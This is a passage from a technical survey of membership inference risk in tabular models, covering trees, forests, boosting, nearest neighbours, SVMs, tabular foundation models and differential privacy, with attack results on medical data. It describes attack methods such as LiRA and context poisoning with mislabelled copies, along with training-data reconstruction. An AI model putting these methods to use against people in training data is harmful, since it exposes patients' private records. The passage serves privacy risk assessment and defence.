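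*Near-Duplicate Families Break Exact-Record Membership Inference* (2026) explains that a model's output on a record absent from the training data can differ greatly depending on whether near-copies of that record are present. An attack that treats both cases as "not a member" misses this difference, even if the attacker can retrain the model perfectly.

Suppose a hospital's data include two visits by the same patient with almost identical measurements. Removing either record alone changes the model's prediction only slightly, so an auditor who checks leave-one-out changes would rate both records as safe. Removing both could change the prediction a great deal, and an outsider who wants to know whether the patient was treated there does not care which visit is in the data. An auditor would have to remove all of a patient's records together to measure that patient's risk.

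## Decision trees and their settings

A decision tree can have a leaf that contains only one training record. That record alone decides the leaf's prediction, so the leave-one-out change is as large as it can be. Whether a tree has such leaves depends on a few training settings.

### How a single tree leaks

A decision tree without limits on its growth keeps splitting until each leaf holds records of only one class. Suppose one patient needed a high dose although everyone with similar measurements needed a low one. A fully grown tree keeps splitting until it has separated this patient from the others, so it gives "high dose" a probability of 1 for these measurements. If the training data had not included this patient, the tree would probably have given "high dose" a probability of 0.

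A minimum leaf size limits this change. Let a leaf hold m training records, k of which belong to the same class as record t, counting t itself. If all the splits stay the same, the leaf's probability for that class is k/m with t and (k − 1)/(m − 1) without it. The difference is

(m − k) / (m × (m − 1)).

Including a record t in a leaf can raise the leaf's predicted probability for t's class. The increase is largest when t is the only record of its class in the leaf, where it equals 1/m for a leaf of m records, counting t. In a leaf of 20 records, the increase is at most 5 percentage points, and only about half a point if 18 of the 20 share t's class. In a leaf with one record, it can be the full 100 points.

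The limit of 1/m doesn't hold if removing t changes the splits. The algorithm chooses each split by comparing candidates on the training records, so when two candidates near the top of the tree score almost equally, one record can decide between them and change everything below.

A depth limit works less directly, by capping the number of leaves. A tree of depth d has at most 2^d leaves, which is 32 for a depth of 5 and 1,024 for a depth of 10. Pêra and colleagues limited their tree to a depth of 10 on the Adult census data. Even if they trained on only half of the roughly 48,000 records, the average leaf held at least 23 people, which helps to explain why their tree leaked so little there.

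A fully grown tree correctly classifies every record it was trained on (its members), unless two identical records have different labels. Apart from that case, a wrong answer shows that a record is not a member. A right answer is strong evidence of membership only if trees trained without the record would usually get it wrong. If a share q of those trees get it right, a right answer multiplies the odds of membership by 1/q. That factor is 1.05 for an ordinary patient's record with q = 0.95, and 50 for an unusual one with q = 0.02. This fits the 2018 results of Truex and colleagues, whose attack on trees identified nearly every member but also wrongly identified many non-members as members.

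In scikit-learn, the default minimum leaf size is 1. Smith, Preen and colleagues (2022) call this default risky in *Safe machine learning model release from Trusted Research Environments*. Their toolkit, SACRO-ML, is for secure facilities where researchers analyse confidential data. Staff can set a higher minimum leaf size in a file that researchers cannot edit, and the toolkit warns researchers who choose risky settings.

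### Forests dilute the signal and reduce the noise

A random forest usually trains each tree on a bootstrap sample of N random draws with replacement from the N training records. The chance that a record is never drawn is (1 − 1/N)^N, or about 37% for large N. Each sample therefore holds about 0.632 × N distinct records, as *Simulation of complex data structures for planning of studies* notes. Forests also usually grow their trees in full, down to a minimum leaf size of 1.

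With bootstrapping, about 63% of the trees in a random forest are trained on any given member record, and if they are fully grown they all classify it correctly. The other 37% are trained without it. If trees trained without the record classify it correctly with probability q, the forest gives the correct class a probability of about q when the record is not in the training set and 0.632 + 0.368 × q when it is. Without bootstrapping, every tree is trained on every record, and the probability for a member is 1.

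| Probability without the record (q) | With the record, bootstrapping | With the record, no bootstrapping |
|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 0.96 | 1 |
| 0.50 | 0.82 | 1 |
| 0.10 | 0.67 | 1 |

Bootstrapping removes about 37% of the change that a training record makes to a forest's predictions, because each tree leaves out about 37% of the records. *Storms prediction* (2008), published before privacy attacks on such models appeared, compares a forest's ordinary predictions for its training records with its "out-of-bag" predictions, which use only the trees that were not trained on the record being predicted. The ordinary predictions were almost perfect, and the out-of-bag ones were much worse. Anyone who trains a forest with bootstrapping can make the same comparison for each person in the data without training another model.

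A forest can still leak more than a single tree, because averaging over many trees makes a small change easier to see. A single tree outputs 0 or 1, so a non-member it classifies correctly looks the same as a member. In a bootstrapped forest of 100 trees, a record that trees not trained on it classify correctly half the time (q = 0.5) gets a probability near 0.50 if it is a non-member and near 0.82 if it is a member. The randomness of growing the trees typically moves the result by only 0.05. The other training records add further variation, which makes members and non-members harder to separate in practice.

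Without bootstrapping, the separation between members and non-members can be nearly perfect. A non-member with q = 0.9 gets a probability of exactly 1 only if all 100 trees are right, which happens about once in 38,000 forests. This requires trees that differ from one another. If each tree also considers every feature at each split, the trees are nearly identical and the forest behaves like a single tree.

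*Extending the Likelihood Ratio Attack to Random Forest Models* (Niehoff, 2025), a bachelor's thesis, supports this account. Niehoff trained 250 forests per experiment on images of handwritten digits and attacked them with LiRA. With a depth limit of 7 and 10 to 50 trees, the AUC stayed below 55%. With a depth limit of 50 and 400 to 500 trees, LiRA found at least 10% of the members at a false positive rate of 0.01%, although training and test accuracy differed by only a few points. The exact share of members found is uncertain because that rate corresponds to only about three false positives if half of the 60,000 images were non-members.

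Niehoff also measured how much including an image in the training data changed the average loss on that image. In the deep forests, the change was 0.20 to 0.49 for the most unusual image of each digit examined, and less than 0.02 for the most typical image of every digit but one. For the unusual images, the change was larger with 10 to 50 trees than with 400 to 500, yet the attack worked better on the larger forests, probably because the additional trees reduced the noise.

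Bootstrapping also matters to an attacker who holds the model itself. Akbarian and Aminifar (2025), in *Membership Inference Attack in Random Forests*, attacked a forest that predicts the survival of colorectal cancer patients, using 31,916 records from São Paulo. Their attacker follows a patient's record down every tree and notes the range of values each numerical feature could take without changing the path. The attacker then intersects these ranges across the trees and uses some known members and non-members to train a classifier on how close a patient's values lie to the edges of the resulting ranges.

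They varied the size of each tree's bootstrap sample from 20% to 100% of the training data, which by the formula above raises the chance that a tree has seen a given patient from 18% to 63%. Attack accuracy rose with the sample size and was highest, at about 75%, without bootstrapping, where the attack identified 86% of members and wrongly labelled 35% of non-members as members. An attacker who has the model itself can also reconstruct training data. In *Trained Random Forests Completely Reveal your Dataset*, Ferry, Fukasawa and colleagues (2024) used the record counts stored in forests to reconstruct whole training sets when the forests were trained without bootstrapping, and most of the data when they were trained with it.

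### Boosting returns to the same errors

Boosting adds only a fraction of each new tree's output to its running total, and this fraction is called the learning rate. An error therefore takes many trees to correct. A record that the model keeps getting wrong has a large remaining error, so later trees tend to have splits that reduce that error.

These repeated corrections weaken the protection that large leaves give. Suppose every leaf holds five records and the learning rate is 0.1. In boosting with squared error, a leaf outputs the average error of its records. If a leaf holds one unusual record and four that are already well predicted, one tree removes a fiftieth of the unusual record's error. If each tree groups that record with a different set of well-predicted neighbours, 10 trees remove 18% of the error and 100 trees remove 87%. A single tree with leaves of five, or a forest of such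 trees, could move the prediction only about a fifth of the way to the record's true value. Boosting has the same limit only if the record shares its leaf with the same neighbours every time.

Training each tree on a small sample of the data does not prevent this. *Low-Cost High-Power Membership Inference Attacks* (2023), which introduced the RMIA attack, describes models of 250 boosted trees trained on the 100-class purchase data. Each tree was trained on a random fifth of the records, so each record was used in about 50 trees. At a false positive rate of zero, RMIA still identified about ten times as many members as the other attacks. Test accuracy was about 53% at all three depth limits tried. In the September 2026 experiment, which used boosted models of the same size trained on the same data, LiRA did better as the depth limit rose. If the two experiments used the same settings, the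 deeper trees exposed more people without predicting any better.

### Which settings raise the risk

Preen and Smith tested how far such settings determine risk in *A hierarchical approach for assessing the vulnerability of tree-based classification models*. They attacked decision trees, random forests and XGBoost models on six two-class datasets. Four are medical: 1,776 intensive-care patients, 1,177 heart-failure patients, 583 people tested for liver disease, and 5,000 synthetic emergency-department records. The other two are the public benchmarks "sick" and "mammography". For every combination of settings, they made 10 random splits of the data, trained a model on each split, and attacked each model using LiRA with 100 shadow models.

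They then ranked the settings by the attack's AUC on each dataset and compared the rankings using Kendall's τ. For two datasets, τ is the share of pairs of settings that have the same order in both rankings minus the share that have opposite orders. If there are no ties, a τ of 0.64 means that 82% of pairs have the same order.

| | Decision tree | Random forest | XGBoost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Combinations of settings | 2,400 | 14,400 | 1,250 |
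| Mean τ between datasets (range) | 0.64 (0.45–0.81) | 0.72 (0.51–0.88) | 0.67 (0.48–0.84) |
| Accuracy of risk rules on the other five datasets (%) | 91.4 | 95.2 | 94.1 |
| Share of flagged settings truly in the riskiest fifth (%) | 68–77 | 80–87 | 76–92 |
| Share of the riskiest fifth that the rules flag (%) | 86–98 | 87–95 | 78–94 |

The last three rows concern rules that Preen and Smith derived from the intensive-care data alone, before training any models on the other datasets. The rules predict whether a combination of settings falls in the riskiest fifth. Their accuracies are less impressive than they look, since calling every combination safe would be right 80% of the time. The last two rows are more informative. The rules identified most of the risky settings, but up to a third of the decision-tree settings they flagged were not among the riskiest.

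| Model type | Settings flagged as high risk |
|---|---|
| Decision tree | Depth limit of 10 or more with a minimum leaf of 5 or fewer, in nearly all combinations. Somewhat shallower trees or larger leaves if the tree considers every feature and always takes the best split |
| Random forest | 50 or more trees with a depth limit of 5 or more, if each split considers a random subset of features. If each split considers all features, only with bootstrapping and small minimum split sizes. Also some forests of 20 deep trees without bootstrapping |
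| XGBoost | Depth limit of 5 or more, with a minimum child weight of 1 for 5 to 10 trees, up to 2 for 15 trees or more, and up to 4 for 75 trees or more |

Most of these rules fit the mechanisms above. Leaf size is central for single trees but hardly matters for large forests, perhaps because averaging over 50 trees makes even a small change visible. The rules don't classify a large forest without bootstrapping or random feature selection as risky, which makes sense if its trees are nearly identical. In XGBoost, the minimum child weight takes the place of a minimum leaf size. Each record counts for p(1 − p), where p is its current predicted probability, so a minimum of 1 requires at least four records. The minimum weight that counts as risky rises with the number of trees, as expected if boosting accumulates small corrections.

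The printed forest rules are not fully reliable. They cover 18.5% of the settings, but the precision and recall on the intensive-care data imply about 22%, so a condition may have been left out or changed.

*Optimizing Local Explanations in Private Tree Ensembles* (2026) reports LiRA attacks, again with 100 shadow models, that beat guessing on some random forests but failed on three datasets. It attributes the failures to the random choice of features at each split. However, Preen and Smith's rules flag more forests that choose features at random than forests that do not, so the size or other properties of those three datasets are a more likely cause.

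Riskier settings did not reliably produce better models. For XGBoost, the attack's AUC had a τ of 0.27 with the model's test accuracy, compared with 0.80 with the generalisation gap. On every dataset except the heart-failure data, the most accurate decision tree had settings that were low risk under the rules. On the heart-failure data, avoiding the settings flagged as risky lowered the tree's own AUC by 0.0011. For forests on the "sick" data, avoiding them lowered the best model's AUC by 0.005 and the attack's by 0.13.

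### One name, many levels of risk

Preen and Smith's scatter plots show how widely risk varies within each model type. The table gives the highest attack AUC across all settings, estimated from the plots. The lowest AUCs are close to 0.5 for nearly every model type and dataset.

| Dataset | Decision tree | Random forest | XGBoost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intensive care | 0.70 | 1.0 | 0.80 |
| Heart failure | 0.65 | 1.0 | 0.70 |
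| Liver disease | 0.75 | 1.0 | 0.80 |
| Emergency department | 0.65 | 0.90 | 0.65 |
| Sick | 0.54 | 0.80 | 0.53 |
| Mammography | 0.52 | 0.63 | 0.52 |

On the intensive-care data, a random forest can be almost perfectly safe from LiRA or almost completely exposed, depending on its settings, a range of about 50 points. In the 2026 experiment of Pêra and colleagues, the correctness attack's average accuracy differed by less than 10 points between the most and least exposed model types. The two results use different measures and datasets, but the gap between them is too large for those differences to explain all of it.

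The risk therefore varies within both decision trees and random forests. If a study trains one model of each type, its ranking depends on the settings chosen. A forest of 100 deep trees without bootstrapping is more exposed than a single deep tree, while a forest of trees with two questions each is probably less exposed than the same deep tree. Averaging over many settings does not solve the problem, because the average depends on which settings are included. Preen and Smith tried five depth limits, including 1 and 2, at which a tree can memorise almost nothing. Leaving those two out would raise the average exposure for every type.

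### Checking the finished tree

Because the type of algorithm alone is a poor guide to a model's exposure, Preen and Smith also looked for warning signs in trained models. They adapted three checks that statistical offices apply before publishing tables and regressions.

- Degrees of freedom: the number of training records should exceed the number of values that define the model, such as the thresholds in its questions, by at least 10.
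- Smallest group: no group of records that receive the same prediction should have fewer than k members. A tree divides people into leaves much as a table divides them into cells.
- Certainty about a class: the model should not give any class a probability close to zero, because that reveals something about everyone in the group.

The researchers flagged a model if it failed all three checks, and compared the flags with LiRA's results on 73,610 combinations of dataset, algorithm and settings. That is roughly the full set of settings on four datasets, which is how many datasets their histograms show. Random forests make up about 80% of the combinations in such a set.

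They conclude that the combined flag is a sufficient but not a necessary sign of vulnerability, so a model can pass the checks and still leak. Attacks had some success against 93% to 99% of flagged models, depending on the measure, but the flag caught only 46% to 51% of the models on which attacks had some success.

"Some attack success" is a weak criterion, however, because it includes any value above zero, and even random guessing finds about 1% of members at a 1% false positive rate. By that measure, 96.5% of flagged models counted as vulnerable, but so did 80% of unflagged ones. The flag separates models better on a second measure, which ranks records by the attack's confidence and subtracts the share of members in the bottom 2% from the share in the top 2%. This difference was above zero for 99% of flagged models and 65% of the others.

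At a 1% false positive rate, LiRA passed the paper's significance test for beating random guessing on only 451 combinations. That count is hard to reconcile with the forests whose attack AUC is close to 1. If the liver data were split into equal thirds, a 1% rate would allow one false positive among about 194 non-members, and seven true positives would be enough for significance. An attack that separates members almost perfectly should find far more than seven. The second measure also suggests an undercount, since it was almost always significant when computed on the top and bottom 1% or 2% of records. The count is therefore better read as a minimum than as evidence that the remaining models are safe.

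## Models that keep their training records

A decision tree stores questions and class counts derived from its training records, whereas an instance-based model stores some or all of the records and uses them for each prediction. The privacy risk of an instance-based model depends on the attacker's access. An attacker with a copy of a k-nearest-neighbours model can read every record in it, while one who can only send queries may learn very little from the answers.

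### One vote in five

Suppose a k-nearest-neighbours model with k = 5 and equal votes stores a patient's record, and an attacker queries the model with that record. The stored copy is at distance zero, so it supplies one of the five votes, and the records of the four nearest other patients supply the rest. Without the patient's record, the fifth vote would have come from the fifth-nearest other patient. Including the record therefore raises the predicted probability of its class by 0.2 if that fifth patient belongs to another class, and changes nothing otherwise.

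When k = 1, a k-nearest-neighbor model always gives a member's class a probability of 1, because the member is its own nearest neighbor and has the only vote. The same happens at any k if the model weights votes by inverse distance, because a record at distance zero outweighs all the others.

The effect on an attack depends on how often a record's neighbours share its class. The table gives the accuracy, in per cent, of the best possible attack when each neighbour shares the record's class independently with the same probability s, the attacker knows s and sees the model's probabilities, and no two records are identical.

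| Chance that a neighbour shares the record's class (s) | k = 1 | k = 5, equal votes | k = 5, votes weighted by distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 52.5 | 52.0 | 61.3 |
| 80% | 60.0 | 54.1 | 83.6 |
| 50% | 75.0 | 59.4 | 98.4 |
| 20% | 90.0 | 66.4 | 100.0 |

In a nearest-neighbor classifier with five equal votes, let s be the probability that a neighbor other than the record itself shares the record's class. If v of the five votes go to that class, the odds that the record is a member are multiplied by (v/5)/s. When s is 80%, even a unanimous vote multiplies the odds by only 1.25, so at a false positive rate of 0.1% an attacker finds at most 0.125% of the members with that value of s.

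This explains why Truex and colleagues' attack reached only 51% to 68% against their model with k = 5. They used scikit-learn, which counts votes equally by default. Choosing distance weighting instead could have moved the model from near the bottom of their ranking to near the top. Distance weighting is riskier even than k = 1, because a non-member usually gets a split vote and any probability below 1 then rules out membership.

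The attacker can sometimes learn more by querying a point other than the target's own record. Long and colleagues give a counterexample for k = 1 with three stored patients, placed on a line that represents one measurement. Patient t is at 0 and needs a low dose, a second patient at −1 also needs a low dose, and a third at 3 needs a high dose. A query at 0 returns "low" whether or not t is in the data, because without t the nearest patient is the one at −1. A query at 1.2 returns "low" if t is in the data and "high" if t is not, because the nearest patient is then the one at 3.

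An attacker who knows the other two records can tell with certainty whether t was in the training data by querying the model at 1.2. The pointwise measure rates t as perfectly safe because it queries only t's own features. Queries like the one at 1.2 are why k-nearest neighbours lacks training stability. A larger k with equal votes limits this leakage. With k = 5, for example, removing one record cannot change any probability by more than 0.2 at any query point. An attacker also has to know roughly where the neighbours lie to choose a revealing point.

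### What the holder of the file gets

None of these limits applies to someone who has the model file. A k-nearest-neighbours model needs the stored records and their labels to make predictions, so a hospital that sends a clinic its model also sends its patients' data. The clinic can then check whether a person is a member with a simple search of the records.

The UK's data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), treats models that contain raw training data by design separately from privacy attacks such as membership inference, through which a model may reveal personal data unintentionally. The ICO's *How should we assess security and data minimisation in AI?* lists k-nearest neighbours and support vector machines as models of this kind. If the training data they contain are personal, storing and using the model counts as processing personal data, and passing it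 to another organisation is a transfer of personal data.

The page is part of the ICO's *Guidance on AI and Data Protection* (2023), which interprets the law but is not a statutory code (ICO, *About this guidance*).

A provider that answers queries online can watch for query patterns that suggest an attack, limit how many queries a user sends and block accounts. The ICO warns that a provider that hands over the whole model loses much of this ability but is still responsible for assessing the risk to the people in the training data.

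Those people may also ask to see or erase their data. Such a request may still be valid when the stored row has no name attached. According to the ICO's *How do we ensure individual rights in our AI systems?*, an organisation that cannot identify someone in its training data must still fulfil the request if the person supplies information that makes identification possible. Erasure is easy for k-nearest neighbours, because deleting the row leaves exactly the model that would have existed without it.

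### Support vector machines

A support vector machine, or SVM, separates two classes with the boundary that leaves the widest margin on either side, and pays a penalty for each record that falls inside the margin or on the wrong side. It scores a new record x by

score(x) = b + Σ αᵢ × yᵢ × K(xᵢ, x),

where xᵢ is a training record, yᵢ is its class (+1 or −1), K measures how similar two records are, and b is a constant. The sign of the score gives the predicted class. Training chooses each weight αᵢ between 0 and a cap C.

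Most records on the correct side of the margin get a weight of 0 and drop out of the sum. The remaining records, the support vectors, lie on the edge of the margin, inside it, or on the wrong side of the boundary. Those inside the margin or on the wrong side get the full weight C. In the hospital's model, the support vectors would be the borderline patients and those whose dose did not fit their measurements.

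Removing a patient's record that is not a support vector leaves the model unchanged, so that patient's leave-one-out change is zero for every query. All the risk falls on patients whose records are support vectors. Someone who has the model file can read these patients' measurements, infer each patient's class from the sign of their term in the model, and see from the term's weight whether the patient was unusual.

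An SVM stores a very small percentage of its training records only if the task is easy. In a 2019 blog post, the ICO expected such a small percentage for a typical training set, which it assumed would hold hundreds of thousands of records. Removing a record that is not a support vector (a record the SVM stores) doesn't change the model, which already classifies that record correctly. Any record that the SVM would misclassify after training without it must therefore be a support vector, so the share of records stored is at least the leave-one-out error rate. The classifiers that Long and colleagues trained on the Adult census data misclassified about 15% of unseen people. An SVM with that error rate, trained on all 48,842 records, would store at least about 7,000 people's records.

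The exception is when K is a plain weighted sum of the features. The formula then reduces to one weight per feature, as in logistic regression, and the provider can discard the records before sharing the model. Some software stores them anyway, so the provider has to check.

SVMs may also leak membership through their outputs. A support vector with a weight strictly between 0 and C has a score of exactly +1 or −1, apart from small numerical errors in training. Few non-members would have scores this close to +1 or −1, so an attacker who sees unrounded scores could identify these members with few false positives. Neither Truex and colleagues nor Pêra and colleagues attacked an SVM, so their comparisons don't show how well this would work.

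### Tabular foundation models

TabPFN and TabICL, two widely used tabular foundation models, learn their parameters from millions of simulated tables, which contain no personal data. To make a prediction for a new patient, a hospital puts its existing patients' labelled rows in the input, called the context. The network compares the new patient's row with these rows through attention, which computes a weighted average over the context and gives more weight to rows it scores as more relevant. This resembles distance-weighted voting, but with a learned measure of similarity.

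The downloadable parameter file therefore contains none of the hospital's patient data, but the hospital's prediction service has to keep the patients' rows, or something computed from them, for as long as it runs. *Efficient Provably Private Classification with a Tabular Foundation Model* tests what a model's answers reveal about the rows in its context, using 1,014 clinical records from the Maternal Health Risk dataset. The researchers drew 4,000 random contexts of 507 rows, with each record in exactly half of them, and ran LiRA on the probability that the model gave each record's true class. LiRA takes little compute here because each new context replaces a newly trained shadow model. They also widened the fitted bell curves to correct for drawing every context from the same small pool, one of the faults that Jälkö and colleagues had found.

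| Model | Attack AUC, all records together | Attack AUC, average record | AUC reached by the most exposed 5% of records |
|---|---|---|---|
| TabPFN v3 | 75.2% | 68.6% | 86.4% |
| TabICL v2 | 76.5% | 70.8% | 97.7% |

The near-100% accuracy against each model's most exposed record is the lower end of a 95% confidence interval. However, it comes from fitted curves rather than counted guesses, and it is the highest of 1,014 such figures. The last column is better evidence that the risk extends beyond one unusual record. With TabICL v2, about 50 of the 1,014 women were almost perfectly identifiable.

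*TabPATE* (Wahdany, Jagielski and colleagues, 2026) attacked TabPFN on five other datasets with 128 random contexts per attack, and varied what the attacker could see and do.

| Attack | What the attacker can do | AUC | Members found at a 1% false positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perturbation | See labels, and test whether small changes to the record alter them | 55% | 1.4% |
| LiRA | See probabilities | 73% | 9.9% |
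| Brainwash | See labels and add rows to the context | 81% | 29.7% |
| LiRA with poisoning | See probabilities and add rows to the context | 96% | 75.4% |

In the last two attacks, the attacker adds copies of the target's record with the wrong label. If the real record is in the context, it counteracts the copies, so the attacker needs more of them to flip the prediction. With 20 copies, the share of members found on a German credit dataset rose from 4.7% to 99.8%. A hospital that chooses its own context rows can prevent this, but a service that learns from rows its users submit may not be able to.

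The 9.9% for ordinary LiRA is uncertain because the paper's results for individual datasets average 17.3%. That average is high mainly because LiRA found 64.3% of the members of a vehicle dataset, compared with at most 10% for each of the other four datasets. The correctness attack had an average AUC of only 53%, which implies a generalisation gap of about 7 points. As with neural networks, the gap does not reflect most of the leakage.

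Wahdany and colleagues also tested TabPFN on larger tables. On Adult, LiRA had an AUC of 57.6% and identified 3.8% of members at a 1% false positive rate. Pêra and colleagues ran the same attack on six model types trained on Adult, and its AUC averaged 50.9%. TabPFN therefore looks more exposed than ordinary models, but the two groups used different training samples and numbers of shadow models, and Pêra and colleagues limited the growth of their decision tree. On Madelon, which has 2,600 records and 500 features, the AUC for TabPFN was 91.5%.

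A provider may also fine-tune a tabular foundation model on private tables, and the changed parameters might then reveal records that are no longer in any context. Capano and Böhler (2026), in *Probing Memorization of Tabular In-Context Learning*, tested this on the model ConTextTab with ten prediction tasks. For each record, they built a context containing only copies of that record, one with each possible label. This context does not indicate which label is correct, so a model that still favours the true label must be drawing on its parameters. Because some records are easy to predict anyway, they compared each result with that of the original model before fine-tuning.

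Across 1,128 test runs, they found signs of memorisation in eight of the ten tasks, with AUCs of up to 67%. They had tried to provoke memorisation by training on one task at a time and repeating the same contexts and queries for up to 500 passes. With 50 query rows per training step, 12% of runs showed memorisation, compared with 1.8% with 512. When they trained on several tasks together with freshly drawn contexts, only one task still showed it, and only after ten passes, whereas two to five are usual in practice. They also counted any calibrated AUC above 50% as detectable, which is a lenient criterion with so many runs. For these models, exposure of the rows in the context is therefore a more pressing risk than memorisation of the training data.

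### Differential privacy and what it costs

A provider can limit what both the answers and the file reveal by replacing the private rows with a differentially private summary. An algorithm A that involves random noise is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for any two datasets D and D′ that differ in one record and any set S of possible results,

Pr(A(D) is in S) ≤ e^ε × Pr(A(D′) is in S) + δ.

Let S be the set of results that lead an attacker to answer "member". By the inequality, the attacker's true positive rate is then at most e^ε times the false positive rate, plus δ. At a false positive rate of 0.1% and with a negligible δ, an ε of 1 limits the attacker to identifying 0.27% of members. An ε of 10 gives a bound far above 100%, so it doesn't restrict the attacker at that false positive rate. The guarantee covers every attack, including those by someone who has the released file.

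TabPATE, a method by Wahdany and colleagues, divides the private rows among many copies of TabPFN. It generates artificial rows from the known range of each feature, and the copies vote on a label for each row. TabPATE adds noise to the vote and releases a label only if the copies agree strongly enough. The labelled artificial rows become the context for the model that users query. One person's record can affect only one copy's vote, and the released context contains no real rows.

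They measured the loss of performance in balanced accuracy, the average of the accuracies on each class, for which guessing scores 50% on their two-class tasks. TabPFN without protection averaged 76.7%, and TabPATE averaged 71.2% at ε = 10 and 55.6% at ε = 1. The TabPATE averages do not match the results listed for each dataset, which average 64.5% at ε = 10 and 62.0% at ε = 1 with the paper's default settings. Protection therefore lowered balanced accuracy by about 5 to 12 points at ε = 10 and about 14 to 21 points at ε = 1. In an attack on the German credit data, LiRA did little better than guessing at either setting, although ε = 10 guarantees almost nothing. Predicting numbers was harder. At ε = 10, the typical error rose from 0.41 to 0.76 standard deviations of the true values, even with part of the privacy budget spent on making the artificial rows more realistic.

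*Efficient Provably Private Classification with a Tabular Foundation Model* introduces PrivTab, which builds the protection into the network. PrivTab limits how much each row can contribute to a fixed-size summary, adds noise, and makes every prediction from the summary alone. Its guarantee uses a number μ in place of ε and δ. Telling whether a given record was in the data is at least as hard as telling whether a single number came from a standard bell curve or from one shifted by μ standard deviations. The table gives the limits that follow from this guarantee, the measured attack AUC on the maternal health records, and the loss in the classifier's own AUC, which measures how well it ranks records by class. The loss is averaged over 33 datasets and is relative to a logistic regression without protection.

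| μ | Most members an attack can find at a 0.1% false positive rate | Highest possible attack AUC | Measured attack AUC, most exposed 5% of records | Loss in the classifier's AUC (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.12% | 51.4% | 51.3% | 12.2 |
| 0.1 | 0.14% | 52.8% | 51.5% | 7.7 |
| 0.4 | 0.36% | 61.1% | 52.6% | 2.6 |
| 1.6 | 6.8% | 87.1% | 55.4% | 0.9 |

A hospital that would otherwise use TabPFN would probably lose more accuracy than the comparison with logistic regression suggests, because TabPFN is usually more accurate than logistic regression. The loss also depends heavily on the size of the table, because the noise stays the same however many rows there are. On a marketing dataset with 45,211 rows, tightening μ from 1.6 to 0.05 lowered PrivTab's AUC from 73.0% to 71.5%. On a blood donation dataset with 748 rows, the same change lowered it from 73.4% to 53.2%, which is close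 to guessing.

PrivTab's guarantee protects one row, on the assumption that each person has only one. For a patient with two visits in the table, the effective μ doubles. If μ is 0.4 per row, an attacker could then find up to 1.1% of such patients at a 0.1% false positive rate, instead of 0.36%.

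## Differences among neural networks: size and architecture

A neural network can make predictions without its training records, so its file contains only weights. If the network has enough weights, however, training can fit some of them to details found in only one record. Networks vary enormously in size. The one that Long and colleagues attacked had a hidden layer of 64 units, while some image generators have more than 2 billion parameters.

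### Why spare parameters help an attacker

Suppose the right dose depends on ten measurements, and the hospital's model also receives 10,000 faint readings unrelated to the dose. One patient needed a high dose although the ten measurements pointed to a low one. A model that uses only the ten measurements can fit this patient only by changing its predictions for similar patients, which raises its loss on them. A model that uses all 10,010 inputs can fit this patient by putting tiny weights on the irrelevant readings, in a combination that matches only this patient. Its predictions for everyone else barely change, so it stays accurate on new patients, but its prediction for this patient depends heavily on whether the record was in the training data.

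Tan, Mason and colleagues (2022), in *Parameters or Privacy*, calculated the size of this effect for linear regression. Their model has p parameters, one per feature, and n training records, with p larger than n. Every training record then has a leverage of 1, which means the model reproduces its label exactly. Many sets of weights do this, and training picks the set with the smallest sum of squares. An attacker who knows the label only has to check for an exact match, so the paper studies an attacker who knows a person's features but not the label.

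With normally distributed features, the predictions for members and for non-members both follow bell curves centred on zero. A member's prediction equals the member's own label, so the width of that curve does not depend on p. A non-member's prediction shrinks towards zero as p grows, because n records say nothing about most directions in a space of p features, and the smallest weights ignore those directions. If the data have many more features than the model uses, the variance of members' predictions is about p/n − 1 times that of non-members' predictions. Once p/n exceeds 2, the best attacker answers "member" when the prediction is far from zero. The formulas give these advantages for a typical record:

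| Parameters per training record (p/n) | Width of members' curve relative to non-members' | Best attacker's advantage (points) |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.0 | 0 |
| 5 | 2.0 | 32 |
| 10 | 3.0 | 48 |
| 100 | 9.9 | 80 |

Below a ratio of 2, non-members have the wider curve, and the attacker's advantage falls as parameters are added. Simulations with 100 records and up to 3,000 features closely matched the theory. Tan and colleagues also found that leakage grew with the number of parameters in three more complex models. One of these reconstructs a patient's blood glucose over time from measurements at irregular hospital visits. The attacker tries to learn whether the patient visited at a particular time.

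The simulated regressions predicted poorly, though. Their average squared error on new records, calculated from a formula, is 3.9 with 200 parameters and 2.0 with all 3,000, the same as predicting zero for everyone. All 3,000 features matter equally in this set-up, and 100 records are too few to determine their weights. The theorem shows how much a large linear model can leak, but these simulations do not show that a useful one would leak as much.

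Penalizing large weights increased exposure to membership inference in this setting. The penalty shrank the predictions for non-members proportionally more than those for members, which made the two curves easier to tell apart.

In their later paper, Tan and colleagues found that regularisation can reverse the effect of size. They trained three kinds of network at many widths: a two-layer network on the 100-class purchase data, a ResNet-18 (a convolutional network) on CIFAR-10, and a transformer for translation. Their attack compared the loss on each record with a threshold learned for that record from shadow models.

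When Tan and colleagues stopped training each network at its lowest error on held-out data, the wider networks were more accurate but also leaked more. When they instead stopped the networks at the same level of leakage, the wider ones were more accurate, and when they stopped them at the same accuracy, the wider ones leaked less. The wider networks needed fewer passes through the data to reach a given point, and Tan and colleagues suggest that they learn the general pattern even faster than they memorise individual records. Leakage also kept rising after the error on held-out data had levelled off, so the last passes increased leakage without improving accuracy.

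Regularisation has to become stronger as the model grows. For logistic regression with a fixed weight penalty, Tan and colleagues proved that the attacker's advantage approaches 100 points as the number of parameters per record increases without limit, even if the attacker uses the same loss threshold for every record. The effect of the number of parameters on leakage therefore depends on how the trainer adjusts the rest of the training. Tan and colleagues do not claim that larger networks have the better trade-off on every task, and they measured only the average advantage.

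### More exposed patients in larger medical models

Knolle, Menten and colleagues (2026), in *Disparate privacy risks from medical AI*, measured the risk to each patient separately in seven datasets: two of chest X-rays and one each of skin photographs, eye scans, mammograms, electrocardiograms and emergency-department records. The datasets range from 16,523 images to 418,007 records. For each dataset they trained 200 networks of about 1.5 million parameters, each on a random half of the patients. They tuned the training settings for accuracy on unseen data and kept the version of each network that generalised best.

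For each record, they fitted LiRA's two bell curves to the outputs of the 200 networks and calculated the attack's AUC on that record as Φ((μ₁ − μ₀)/√(σ₁² + σ₀²)). μ₁ and σ₁ are the mean and standard deviation for networks trained with the record, μ₀ and σ₀ are those for networks trained without it, and Φ(z) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below z. They gave each patient the highest AUC among that patient's records, because an attacker who recognises one record has identified the patient.

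They included or excluded all of a patient's records together because, in early experiments, sampling records individually had underestimated the risk to patients with several similar records.

In all seven datasets, LiRA's AUC across all records was close to that of random guessing, but a small group of patients was highly exposed. There were too few of them to noticeably raise the overall AUC. Chance cannot explain their exposure. With about 100 networks trained on each record and 100 trained without it, chance typically shifts a record's AUC by around 0.04, far too little to raise it from 0.5 to 0.95.

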